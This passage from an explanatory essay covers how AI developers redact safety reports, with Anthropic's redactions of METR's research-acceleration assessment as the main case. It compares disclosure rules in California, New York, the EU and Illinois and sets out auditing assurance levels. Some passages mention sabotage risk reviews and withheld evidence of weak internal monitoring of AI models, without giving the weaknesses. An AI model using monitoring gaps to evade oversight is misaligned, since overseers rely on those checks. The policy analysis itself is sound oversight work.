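Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about.

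The commercial reason would apply in any industry. The roadmap reason is a security argument with rival laboratories in place of attackers. It has some force, because Anthropic's competitors are in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" and could quickly use a training method they had not discovered themselves. Whether this would make the world less safe depends on whether faster rivals are a danger, as Anthropic believes they are.

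Critics worry that a company could give the same explanation when it only wanted to protect its lead or avoid embarrassment, a concern Cofone and Strandburg raise about scoring systems. At the time, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena could let elected officials see the evidence without making it public.

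The November case gives this suspicion little support. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the two findings most awkward for it, that its research was accelerating sharply and that its own report had understated this. A company looking for a pretext would have cut those first. But the good outcome depended on Anthropic's restraint, and the agreement would not have stopped a less scrupulous company from cutting more.

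### Where the law draws the line

After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, the state asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to consider the question. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers can publish general information about risks without weakening security. On this view, transparency conflicts with security only over details, such as how a particular safeguard works, so a company has no security reason to hide which dangers it has tested for or what it concluded. The report also cites the tobacco industry, whose own researchers knew about the harms of smoking while the public did not.

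The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows this approach. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts much of the same text. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table covers the code's rules for the most capable models.

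| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The company's safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | Much as in California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Authorities only | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model report, and incident reports |
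| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | Much as in California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Outside checks | No required audit; the company must state how far outsiders took part in its assessments | No required audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions such as a model no riskier than one already assessed |

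When a company redacts a document, California requires it to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and to keep the original for five years. This deters false redactions, because an investigator could later compare the two versions. But no official automatically reads the original when the company publishes, so a weak justification may go unchallenged for years. A company can also redact trade secrets without having to show that the removed passage would help anyone cause harm.

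The EU's arrangement is almost the reverse of California's. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only where one is needed, but the EU's AI Office receives the full documents, redacted only where national security law requires it. A European official can therefore notice when a public summary is more favorable than the full report, while in California someone would first have to suspect a problem.

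Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two state laws but is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, will reveal more if auditors read the original documents and the data behind them than if they only confirm that the company has followed its published procedure. An auditor who checked only the procedure would have passed the February survey without noticing the missing answer.

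These redaction rules do little about evidence that a company leaves out from the start. California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a serious omission, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Cautious wording such as "not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to challenge under such a rule, and perhaps it should be hard.

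### Levels of assurance

Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency cannot settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so that the auditors can give the public a verdict it can rely on. Brundage, who had defended OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, now leads a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

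A verdict is useful only if readers know how hard the auditor looked, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with limited access. It is close to the best outside evaluations that companies already allow.
- **AAL-2** goes deeper into the company's practices and relies less on what the company says about itself. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
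- **AAL-3** demands still stronger evidence than AAL-2, which current methods cannot yet fully supply.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception, reliable enough to support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other.

On this scale, METR's October review offers low assurance because it examined one document, written by the company. The November assessment had much better access and included interviews, but METR still depended on data that Anthropic selected and supplied. Neither review was designed to detect falsified records. METR did not suggest that Anthropic had falsified any, but readers could tell from a label such as AAL-1 that nobody had ruled it out.

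The higher levels of access create a security risk, because an auditor who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems methodically. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such a theft would do far more damage if the auditor had access at the top two levels. Auditors would therefore often do better to work on the developer's premises, under the precautions used in technical audits, than to take copies away.

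### A test for withheld details

These cases suggest two questions about any detail a developer leaves out of a safety report: would it help an attacker, and could an independent party confirm that it would? The table applies both questions to the details that Anthropic withheld or got wrong in its reports, and to METR's November evidence. The answers in the second column are judgements, and the second row is the most open to dispute.

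| Detail missing from public view | Would it help an attacker? | Who could confirm this |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that suggest weak monitoring | Probably, until the company fixes the weakness | A reviewer with the internal report |
| What drives the research speed-up | It would help rivals; an attacker gains little directly | A reviewer who understands model training |
| Doubt about whether the speed-up exceeds two | No | Anyone who can compare both versions |
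| A missing answer in a staff survey | No | A reviewer with the survey responses |

If only the company can judge whether a detail is dangerous, outsiders cannot tell a sound reason for withholding it from a pretext. An independent reader who sees the withheld text can tell the difference without publishing it. For example, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR judged the redactions justified on balance and found that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

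This check can be quick because the reviewer needs to read only a sample of the redactions. Suppose a report has 20 redactions, of which five are unjustified. A reviewer who picks five at random and reads the hidden text has an 81% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction (1 − 3,003/15,504). The company would not know in advance which five the reviewer would pick, so it would have a reason to justify all 20. The reviewer would also need the right to publish the result. In November, METR could report that redactions had affected its findings, but could not restore a passage that it thought the public should see.

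A detail that fails the first question should be public, unless the company has a commercial reason to withhold it and says that the reason is commercial. Trade secrets can deserve protection, but a company that labels them "security" makes its real security redactions less believable. The city in the grants example could accept a supplier's commercial reasons for not explaining its training methods, but it should not accept them for withholding how often the model ranks applications wrongly, because the city needs that figure to decide whether to use the model.

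When a detail would help attackers, a less exact version often would not. METR's readers in October learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, but not where the weaknesses were. A developer can also set a later date for publishing the detail, because a monitoring flaw stops being dangerous once the company has fixed it, and a training method loses its value once rivals have found it too. California requires developers to keep the originals for five years but does not require anyone to publish them later.

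Reviewers can also tell readers how much the missing evidence matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can therefore check METR's reasoning against most of the evidence. Readers of the November assessment, by contrast, know that most of the best evidence is missing and that the estimate of a doubling is largely one team's judgement. A second team with the same access could show how much the estimate depends on who makes it, without publishing any of the evidence.
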